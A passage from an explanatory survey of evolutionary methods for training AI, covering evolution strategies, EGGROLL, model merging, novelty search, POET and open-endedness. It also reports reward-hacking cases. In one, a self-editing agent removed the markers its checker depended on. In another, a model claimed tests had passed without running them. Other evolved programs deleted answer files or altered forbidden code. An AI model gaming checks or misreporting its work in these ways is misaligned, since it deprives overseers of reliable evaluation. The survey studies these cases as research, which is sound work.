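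*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to all the weights of seven Qwen and Llama models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, using a population of only 30 copies. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) credits this work with breaking a long-held assumption that the method needed thousands of copies. The task was Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

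Across the seven models, average accuracy rose from 8% to 44% with the evolution strategy and to 29% with GRPO. The smallest model rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with the evolution strategy, but to no more than 0.5% with GRPO. Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolutionary run, which should have favoured GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a 7-billion-weight model for answering briefly. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to write short strings of meaningless symbols unless a penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. When trained with the evolution strategy, it did not learn to do this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues think this is because the evolution strategy optimises reward across many nearby settings of the weights, so a trick that stops working when the weights change slightly brings little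 reward. The experiment covered one model and one task, with four runs per setting.

### Cheaper noise

Making copies is manageable with a population of 30 but not with thousands, because every copy needs as many random numbers as the model has weights, and a graphics processor (GPU) spends most of its time moving those numbers around. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, a method that needs far fewer random numbers for each copy.

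Most of a model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, and ordinary noise needs a random number for each. EGGROLL draws one list of 4,096 numbers for the rows and another for the columns, and the noise in each entry is the product of its row's number and its column's number. That takes 8,192 random numbers. In general,

E = (1/√r) AB<sup>T</sup>

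where E is the noise matrix and A and B are tall, thin matrices with r columns each. The number r is the rank of the noise, and a rank of 1 usually works. If x is the input to the layer and W its weight matrix, a copy's output is then

(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r) A(B<sup>T</sup>x)

Every copy uses the same W, so the GPU can process a large batch of copies at once and add a small correction for each. Sarkar and colleagues report that this makes training about a hundred times faster for large populations of billion-weight models, reaching up to 91% of the speed of just running the model. Each copy can vary only in a very restricted way, but the update isn't restricted because it adds up the noise of many copies.

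The largest population had 1,048,576 copies of a small language model and ran on a single GPU. The model was trained from scratch using only whole numbers from about −127 to 127, which are awkward to use with gradient methods. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a standard model of the same depth and width trained with backpropagation on the same amount of data per step. Small populations did much worse. The largest run used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the standard model, so the result is mainly of interest where data is scarce and computing is plentiful.

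For fine-tuning, Sarkar and colleagues mostly used RWKV-7, a family of language models whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text. With the same hardware and time, EGGROLL raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's score on Countdown to 35%, compared with 23% for GRPO. EGGROLL also improved a 14-billion-weight model from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 one. GRPO needed too much memory to run on that model. Using RWKV-7 helped EGGROLL because the saved memory can hold more copies of the model. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, EGGROLL matched GRPO but did not outperform it.

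In a later analysis, *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated that rank-1 noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of the update for a matrix of width 4,096, which supports its use. But they also constructed a function on which this noise pushes the weights away from the best solution. The problem disappears when the noise is small enough for the score to follow a simple curve. Their own version scores each direction of noise once, while EGGROLL scores it twice with opposite signs. In the same training time, their version did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 tests and significantly worse in none.

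### Replications and forgetting

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, took Qiu and colleagues' code and compared it with a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO won seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points. Two models appear in both papers, and their Countdown scores show where the disagreement lies:

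| Model | Paper | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Abdi and colleagues report each run's peak. But GRPO's scores changed far more between the papers than the evolution strategy's did, so much of the original lead probably came from a weak GRPO baseline.

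Abdi and colleagues mainly object that the evolution strategy damages a model's other abilities. When they used it to train the Qwen model on Countdown, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, kept falling, eventually by about 10%. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed level. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that one model, one small training set and one other test are too little evidence to distinguish general forgetting from overfitting to the training examples.

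Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, ran a broader test in which a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model learned four tasks in succession. With 100 steps per task, the evolution strategy stayed competitive with GRPO. But the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy, while it rose slightly to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, the model gained two points with the evolution strategy and lost one with GRPO. With 300 steps per task, the model trained with the evolution strategy learned each task better but clearly got worse at the earlier ones.

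Hoy and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy had moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO. Their explanation is that most weights barely affect the score on a given task. The noise in those weights has nothing to do with which copies score well, so each step moves them at random. Once the program has put the scores on a standard scale, a step made from N copies gives each such weight a random change with variance α²/N. Over T steps and d weights, the expected squared distance is

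α²dT/N

where α now includes the factor 1/σ. Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075, N = 30 and 100 steps per task. With 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87 and 173. Almost all the movement was therefore drift in the biologist's sense.

This also helps explain how 30 copies can train billions of weights. By Kaya and Hashemi's formula, estimating the gradient for a single matrix of width 4,096 from 30 directions of noise gives an error about 750 times as large as the gradient. The method can still learn if nearly all of that error falls on weights that don't matter for the task. Those weights may matter for other tasks, which would explain the forgetting. A population of 3,000 would reduce the drift tenfold for the same number of steps, but would need a hundred times as many evaluations. The link between drift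 and forgetting is unproven, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* argues that the distance the weights move has not been shown to predict forgetting in general.

### Runs that copy one another

Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced population-based training in 2017. It trains the weights by gradient descent as usual and evolves the training settings, such as the learning rate, which people otherwise choose by guesswork and repeated runs.

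Several training runs start at the same time with different settings. Every so often, a run that is doing badly replaces its weights and settings with those of a run that is doing well, changes the copied settings slightly, and continues training. Suppose run A has reached 64% with a learning rate of 0.0002 and run D has reached only 52%. Run D copies A's weights and learning rate, raises the rate to 0.00024, and continues from 64%.

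This is Lamarckian inheritance, since the copy receives everything that the other run learned. The settings can also change during training, so the surviving lineage ends up with a schedule of settings rather than a single value. But a run may be ahead because of a lucky start, and its learning rate then spreads along with its weights even if it didn't help. Frequent copying also favours settings that improve results quickly over ones that would do better in the end.

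*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies population-based training to the later stages of training a language model. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, a population of 16 reached higher accuracy than a population of 8 and tried about 1.8 times as many combinations of settings. Both had 66 hours, but each member is a separate training run, so the larger population presumably used about twice as much computing. Accuracy was also taken from the best member at its best moment, and the best of 16 will tend to beat the best of 8 by luck alone.

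### Merging several parents

A model can also inherit weights from more than one parent. People who publish open models often fine-tune the same base model for different purposes and then average the results, choosing the proportions by intuition. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI had evolution choose them. In the simplest case, with parents P and Q, each layer of the merged model is

W = λW<sub>P</sub> + (1 − λ)W<sub>Q</sub>

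where λ is a mixing ratio that can differ from layer to layer. The genome is the list of ratios, so for two parents with 32 layers evolution searches over 32 numbers instead of billions. Each candidate only has to be mixed and tested, with no further training. A second method leaves the weights alone and evolves the route that the input takes through the parents' layers.

*Synergies with Generative AI* describes a well-known case that combined a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models over 100 to 150 generations, to produce a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. Two of the source models had accuracies of 0.18 and 0.31. The combined models scored 0.52 with mixed weights, 0.36 with rerouted layers, and 0.56 with both. In another case, the Japanese model was merged with one that interprets images, and the result called a green traffic light blue, as Japanese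 speakers do.

The three models in the mathematics case were all fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, and this shared ancestor is a large part of why averaging works. A weight's role depends on the units it connects, and the order of those units is arbitrary. Consider two networks, each with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units. In the first, unit 1 passes on x₁, unit 2 passes on x₂, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. The second is the same network with its hidden units swapped, so unit 1 passes on x₂, unit 2 passes on x₁, and the output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both networks calculate x₁ − x₂. If we average their weights, both units pass on the mean of x₁ and x₂, the output weights average to zero, and the merged network always gives zero.

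Networks trained separately from random starting weights almost certainly arrange their units differently. Reordering one network's units to match the other's can help correct this, but only if the two have the same design. Models fine-tuned from one base inherit the same arrangement, and fine-tuning rarely disturbs it. Unlike the sentences of a prompt, their weights therefore have fixed places, as genes do.

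Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the model trained by the evolution strategy with those of the model trained by GRPO, in proportions from one quarter to three quarters. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, and some mixtures did better than both, even though the two methods had moved the weights in almost perpendicular directions. Common ancestry also affects whether training data can pass a hidden trait from one model to another.

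## What makes such a search open-ended?

Most of the searches described so far work towards a score fixed in advance. Biological evolution has no such target, yet it has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Researchers call a process open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and worth building on. They study such processes partly because rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent an ordinary search from reaching it.

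### When the goal gets in the way

In a deceptive problem, the steps that lead to the goal look like steps away from it, so a search that rewards only visible progress will discard them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you try to pull your fingers out. To get free, you first have to push them further in.

Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones:

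ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μ<sub>i</sub>)

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, the μ<sub>i</sub> are the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of past novelties, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. Suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres has a novelty of 0.5, because its two nearest neighbours are each half a metre away. One that stops at 9 metres has a novelty of 6.5.

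Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots in mazes. Each robot had a small neural network as its controller, and evolution started with simple networks and gradually added to them. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing where no other robot had. A third version chose parents at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

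| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, which had dead ends near the goal, rewarding robots for getting close to the goal worked no better than choosing parents at random. Removing the outer walls made novelty search fail too, because a robot could always do something new by wandering further into the empty space outside.

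Novelty search still depends on the designer's choices. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, the goal was a place, and they compared robots by where they finished. When they compared robots only by their distance from the goal, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. They had also designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result doesn't show how common deceptive problems are. But novelty search also evolved two-legged robots that walked further than robots selected for walking far. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, a later paper, argues that more ambitious goals are more deceptive, because closeness to a harder goal is a worse guide for the search.

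### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search does not favour a fast robot over a slow one if both behave in familiar ways. Quality-diversity methods search for many different kinds of candidate and try to improve each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the best-known of these methods, MAP-Elites, which AlphaEvolve and many other systems have since borrowed.

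The user chooses a score and a few features, and the features divide the candidates into the cells of a grid. Each cell keeps only the best candidate found for it. At each step, the program picks an occupied cell at random, mutates its candidate, and measures the offspring's score and features. The program then puts the offspring in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse candidate.

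Suppose the candidates are robots, the score is speed in km/h, and the features are height and weight, with two categories each. With invented numbers, three steps might go like this:

| Step | Parent | Offspring | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 5 | 2 | 3 | empty |
| 1 | Tall, light (3) | Tall, heavy, speed 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
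| 2 | Tall, heavy (1) | Tall, light, speed 6 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | Short, light (5) | Short, light, speed 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 |

The offspring in step 1 is the slowest robot so far, but it survives because it has no competitor in its cell. In step 2 it becomes the parent of the fastest robot, and a search that kept only the fastest three would have lost that lineage. The offspring in step 3 is faster than two of the survivors, but it loses to the robot in its cell. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker agents in its archive, which gives their descendants a similar chance.

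A computer can easily measure a robot's height but not the mood of a poem. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), a language model writes variations on a text and also judges their quality and how they differ. On creative writing tasks, this method found good texts across more of the chosen range than searches without quality-diversity did. Human raters agreed reasonably well with the model's judgements. That check matters because a search guided by a model's ratings will tend to find texts the model overrates.

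MAP-Elites isn't open-ended, however. A grid has a fixed number of cells, and once each holds the best candidate possible, nothing more can happen.

### Letting the problems evolve

Nature keeps producing new problems as well as new solutions. Tall trees, for example, are a problem for animals that eat leaves, and giraffes are one solution. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, built a system in which both evolve. Its problems are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A course's genome is a short list of numbers that set the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the size and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker. POET starts with one flat course and repeats three operations:

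1. It mutates courses whose agents are doing well. It accepts a new course only if its first agent scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are much too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel. When there are too many courses, the oldest are retired.
2. It trains every agent on its own course, using an evolution strategy like that of Salimans and colleagues.
3. It tries out agents on each other's courses. If a visitor beats a course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

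In one POET run, the agent on a flat course learned to move in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and after several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. POET then copied the standing agent back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching one. With equal training, the standing gait scored 349 there and the crouching gait 309. When Wang and colleagues turned off copying between courses and trained the crouching agent for 3,000 more iterations, it never stood up.

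POET solved courses that other methods could not. When the researchers trained new agents directly on five of POET's courses, the best scores ranged from about 14 to 40, far below the 230 that counted as success. Some agents walked up to an obstacle and stood still, because a fall lost them 100 points. The researchers also trained agents on a curriculum that started on flat ground and gradually approached the target course. These agents often solved the easier targets but not the harder ones.

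These comparisons favour POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. POET isn't guaranteed to solve a particular course chosen in advance, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The curriculum also received only as much training as POET had spent on the line of courses leading to the target, not counting its training on all the other courses. A comparison of POET with and without transfers avoids both problems. POET solved some courses in the hardest category in all three runs with transfers, but none in the three runs without them.

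POET's list of numbers can describe only a limited range of courses, so it must eventually run out of new ones. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a neural network that generates the terrain in much finer detail. It also measures a course's novelty without describing its terrain, by checking whether the course ranks the agents in a new order. A walker that keeps one leg raised comes last on flat ground, where the gait wastes energy, but may come first among high stumps. The same test could work for tasks other than walking.

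### Tasks that a model finds interesting

A program can produce endless tasks that an agent could learn but nobody would care about, such as the same obstacle course with one stump moved by a centimetre. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to choose interesting tasks, on the theory that a model trained on human writing has learned what people find interesting.

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a model also writes the tasks. It reads a few related tasks from an archive, proposes a new one, and writes the code for its environment. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is, for example, surprising or worthwhile. The separate check helps because the whole archive won't fit in a prompt, and because models are often better at judging ideas than at producing good ones. Code can describe far more kinds of task than POET's numbers can, so the search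 is limited mainly by which tasks the model proposes and accepts.

Using a language model to judge what is interesting brings back a problem that novelty search was meant to avoid. Lehman and Stanley argued that nobody can tell in advance which steps will lead to progress, and a language model presumably can't either. It may reject a task that seems dull but would have taught an agent something essential. Gurkan and colleagues found that models also tend to drift back to familiar forms when they mutate programs, and a model judging with the same bias may not correct this.

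### Opponents that keep changing

Competition also produces new problems, since every improvement by one side makes the task harder for the other. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, which is how Google DeepMind's Go programs surpassed human players. But self-play can stop making progress when both sides settle into one style of play.

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) try to prevent this by having a language model write the strategies as code. The simplest version of their method improves strategies through competition alone. Another collects strategies that differ from earlier ones, regardless of how well they do. A third does both, and Dharna and colleagues consider it the most promising. They tested these versions on a chase between a pursuer and an evader, and on a game in which an attacker tries to get past a language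 model's defences.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied a longer arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share one computer memory, and each tries to make the others crash, often by overwriting their code. The title refers to biologists' use of the Red Queen from *Through the Looking-Glass* to describe species that must keep evolving to keep up with their rivals.

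In a battle between N warriors over T time steps, those still running share N/T points equally at each step. Suppose two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through. They split the one point awarded in the first half, and the survivor gets all of the point awarded in the second, so the scores are 1.5 and 0.5. A warrior therefore gains by surviving and by eliminating its opponents early.

Kumar and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 warriors written by people. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 96.3% of the human ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% on average. Most had learned to beat one opponent and few others. Without evolution, best-of-eight sampling from the same model produced warriors that together beat 22.1% of the human ones. This comparison is weak evidence of evolution's value, because each evolved warrior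 took 1,000 iterations rather than eight attempts.

They then ran the search in rounds, each time using MAP-Elites to evolve a new warrior against all the previous winners, which stayed unchanged. Across 96 runs with different starting warriors, the winners became more general, beating or tying a growing share of 317 human-written warriors they had not trained against. One of the best beat 80% of them.

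Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A were also 77% less common when warriors faced up to ten previous winners than when they faced only the latest one. Such cycles let a search keep changing without improving. Removing the grid from MAP-Elites, so that all candidates competed for one place, worsened the search's results, especially in later rounds.

The winners of different runs also became more alike in which opponents they beat, although their code did not. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. It could still be a problem for open-ended search, because an arms race can make competitors stronger but less varied.

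### New to whom?

"New and worth building on" is too vague to test. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition based on an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict the next ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended to that observer if its outputs are both

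- novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]; and
- learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

With invented errors, part of such a record might look like this:

| Outputs seen | Error on the 4th | Error on the 5th | Error on the 6th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The errors rise along each row, because later outputs are harder to predict from the same experience, and fall down each column, because more experience makes any given output easier to predict. Similarly, a physics student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but studying each theory helps them predict the next.

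The definition rules out a television that shows only random noise. The observer soon learns how the noise is distributed, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. It also rules out a television that keeps switching to unrelated channels, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the new ones.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues consider the Go program AlphaGo open-ended to expert players because, as it trained, it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied its earlier ones. An observer who already knew perfect play would find nothing new in it, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. Even an open-ended system can miss a great deal. Researchers later beat strong Go programs of this type with strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn.

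The definition also depends on how the observer measures error. Suppose a television shows noise on a screen that grows every day, and the observer is still working out how often a dot is white. Larger pictures produce more total errors, which makes the television novel, and each new picture slightly improves the observer's estimate, which makes it learnable. The television is no longer novel if the observer counts errors per dot. Hughes and colleagues leave this choice to the observer, who must make it before knowing anything about the system. The observer's choice of what to predict then determines what counts as interesting. This makes the definition precise, but people with different interests can still disagree about whether a system is open-ended.

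To apply the definition, they suggest asking people, training a program to predict the outputs, or using a language model as the judge. The last option is the cheapest, but it would be circular for a system like *OMNI-EPIC*, which already uses a model to choose which tasks to keep. If the same model did both jobs, the test would mostly show that the tasks had passed the system's own selection.

### Has any system kept going?

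No artificial system has been shown to produce novelty indefinitely, and no experiment could show this, because every experiment ends. Hughes and colleagues therefore also define open-endedness over a limited time, so researchers can ask how long a system keeps producing novelty before it levels off.

AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before they started to level off. It had 25 billion possible tasks, but they weren't varied enough, and its neural network was too small. The original POET was limited in a similar way by the short list of numbers that defined its environments. In Digital Red Queen, the winning warriors' behaviour changed less and less from round to round. The setup was partly responsible, because each new winner makes up a smaller share of the opponents that the next warrior faces.

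Earlier systems without a fixed goal slowed down too. Lehman and Stanley report that Tierra and similar worlds struggled to keep producing novelty, and innovation appeared to slow in Polyworld, where simulated creatures competed to survive. Geb, a later world of the same kind, passed Mark Bedau and colleagues' statistical test for unbounded evolution. But its creatures seemed far less diverse and complex than living things, which suggests the test measures only part of what people mean by open-ended.

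Wang and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field still had no satisfactory way to measure unbounded innovation. They proposed a measure and called the enhanced POET's results "a definitive demonstration of open-endedness". That claim is too strong for a finite run in a world of obstacle courses. A richer way of describing terrain does, however, let the system produce new courses for longer before they run out.

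Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models were not open-ended, because a model trained on fixed data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned to predict that data. They accept that this argument weakens when developers retrain a model on new data, or when a model receives outside results in its context. Many systems in this field now provide such results by running the code that a model writes and showing it the output. Nobody has measured how long such a system can keep surprising an observer who is learning from it.

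## What does selection favour when the score is imperfect?

Even an open-ended search needs a rule for deciding which candidates to keep, and that rule rarely captures everything its designers want. Selection favours whatever raises the score, so a candidate that scores well without doing the task passes on its traits as readily as one that does the task. AI researchers call this reward hacking, whether the trick looks cunning or is clearly accidental.

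### How far a misleading instruction spreads

Suppose four prompts tell a model how to answer customers' questions, and a second model scores the answers. One prompt includes the instruction "Say that you have checked every fact." The answering model checks nothing, but the scorer gives higher marks to answers that mention checking, so this prompt has two offspring. Two of the others have one each, and the last has none.

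The Price equation works for any trait, so it can track this instruction as well as the score:

change in the mean of z = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is 1 for a prompt that carries the instruction and 0 for one that doesn't, so the mean of z is the share of prompts that carry it. As before, w is a prompt's number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the mean z of its offspring minus its own z. Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both taken over the four parents.

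| Prompt | z | w | w × z | w × Δz, exact copying | w × Δz, 80% of copies keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |

The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z, or 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. This is the part of the change due to selection. With exact copying, the second term is zero, so the share of carriers rises from 25% to 50%.

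Now suppose each copy keeps the instruction with probability 0.8. The carrier's offspring have an expected z of 0.8, so Δz is −0.2 and the second term is 2 × (−0.2) / 4 = −0.1. The expected share of carriers is 25% + 25% − 10% = 40%.

Unfaithful copying therefore slows the spread but doesn't stop it. If carriers went on having three times as many offspring as the other prompts, their share would level off at 70%. The share would fall in the first generation only if copying lost the instruction more than half the time. A designer wants good instructions to be copied faithfully, but the append operators that Chong and colleagues found best at passing on behaviour would presumably pass on this fault too.

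### Hitchhiking

Suppose instead that the scorer is sound, and that the successful prompt was given two offspring because it contains a useful instruction, "Answer the question before giving any background." It also contains "Never mention other companies' products", which has no effect on the score. With exact copying, both instructions rise from 25% to 50%. If each instruction has a 0.8 probability of being kept in each copy, the expected share of each is 40%. The second instruction spreads only because it is in the same prompt as the first, an effect called hitchhiking. In a similar way, OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins.

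In animals and plants, offspring tend to inherit neighbouring genes on a chromosome together, while crossover often separates distant ones. A program that copies whole prompts keeps all their sentences together, so any sentence in a winning prompt can hitchhike, spreading even if it didn't improve the score. Useful traits can also disappear this way. If the winning prompt lacks a warning that the others contain, and the score doesn't test for it, the warning becomes rarer. Agents that learn from stored experience may lose caution in a similar way.

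The Price equation gives the same numbers for the misleading instruction and the hitchhiker, because covariance measures only how a trait and success vary together. To find out whether an instruction caused the success, a researcher has to delete it and rescore the prompt enough times to rule out chance. If the score stays the same, the instruction was a hitchhiker.

### Loopholes before language models

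Reward hacking doesn't require intelligence. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One is about GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software and found several loopholes in how it was scored. In one test, GenProg had to fix a program that sorted numbers, and its score depended on whether the output was in order. It made the program always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order.

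In another test, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code, with nothing to compare, gave every candidate a perfect score. When all candidates have the same score, the covariance between score and offspring is zero, so selection can no longer improve anything.

Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction. His system measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

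Ofria then varied the test's inputs to match the normal environment. Some tasks speed up reproduction, and the organisms evolved to perform these only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then reproduce faster outside it. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors.

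### An agent that removed the evidence

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a similar case in which a language model made the edits. Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text when its context was very long. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had not run any.

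Each agent attempted three programming tasks and could earn up to two points on each. The first point was for leaving no imaginary tool calls in the log. The second, available only after the first, was for using tools in every call to the model. To detect imaginary calls, the scaffold put special markers in the log whenever it really ran a tool. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the checker counted this as an imaginary call.

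After 150 iterations, agent 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting the model's text when it described a tool call that had not happened. Agent 114 had a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had stopped writing the markers that the checker looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing even though the model could still invent tool results.

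The system's archive records each agent's ancestry and the edits that produced it, so Zhang and colleagues could see that the edit that led to agent 114 had removed the markers. If they had relied on the score alone, they would have chosen agent 114 over the more honest agent 96. They might also have missed the problem if they had read only a description of the edit, because a comment in the new code, "Use structured format instead of text markers", sounds like routine tidying.

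The agents could not see the checking code while they edited themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that hacking was more frequent when agents could see the code, which suggests that a model can use what it reads about a test to get around it. But the case doesn't show that the model intended to cheat, because an edit that removed the markers by mistake would have earned the same score.

### Faulty evaluators in 2025 and 2026

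Many recent hacks exploit an evaluator that measures something useful but does not check whether the program followed the rules. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) involved balancing work across the many specialised subnetworks, called experts, that make up some language models. One program achieved an excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. An AlphaEvolve user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* described a program that created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length.

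A language model keeps a cache of information about earlier tokens. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved rules for what to discard when the cache has to shrink. The evaluator did not check that a program stayed within its budget of cache entries. After finding a hack that exploited this, the researchers added the check, corrected two evolved programs and tested them again.

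In another run, the search ended with a program that had altered code meant to be off limits. The researchers rejected it and instead reported a program from iteration 1073, which the search had discarded. They acknowledge that the reported program may have come from a lucky lineage, since they had only one such run. The standard prompt hadn't mentioned the markers around the code the model was allowed to change, so the model may not have had the information it needed to follow the rule.

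Language models can be poor evaluators in other ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes two cases that used MAP-Elites. The first is ACES, a system that tries to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. One model writes a puzzle and its solution, and another reads the code and labels the skills required. In an experiment that began with three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that described simple puzzles as needing difficult skills, and the second model repeated those descriptions in its labels. Most of the archive filled up, and the puzzles looked far more varied than they were. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model the code without the comments.

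The second case, Rainbow Teaming, evolves prompts that make a target model respond unsafely, so that developers can find its weaknesses. At first, a prompt's fitness was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's response was unsafe. Some of the evolved prompts were so unusual that the classifier misclassified safe responses as unsafe, and the archive filled with prompts that didn't work. The researchers replaced the classifier's score with a judge that compares responses, because they found the judge harder to fool.

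### Safety in open-ended search

In these cases, the researchers could say what the score should have measured. An open-ended search has no such target, and Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) argue in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that this makes the search harder to control. They distinguish the designer's ideal objective, which includes safety, from what the search rewards (explicit incentives) and what the resulting agents pursue if they can learn (agent incentives).

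Someone who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, so the explicit incentive is close to the ideal objective. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentives are a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something valuable. Biological evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, but it produced human intelligence. It also gave humans desires that used to promote reproduction, such as the desire for sex, which they can now satisfy without reproducing by using birth control.

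Ecoffet and colleagues don't consider this divergence entirely bad. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, depends on their ability to pursue goals other than reproduction. Most AI safety research tries to keep an agent's goals close to those its designers intended, but an open-ended search might produce something better by letting them diverge. Human evolution is not a very reassuring example, however, because people judge its outcome by values it helped give them. If an AI system's goals diverged from ours, the result might likewise be good by the system's values but not by ours.

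Attempts to steer living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable an artificial search is by copying it partway through, continuing each copy with different random numbers, and seeing how far the copies diverge. If they diverge a lot, a safe result from one run is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

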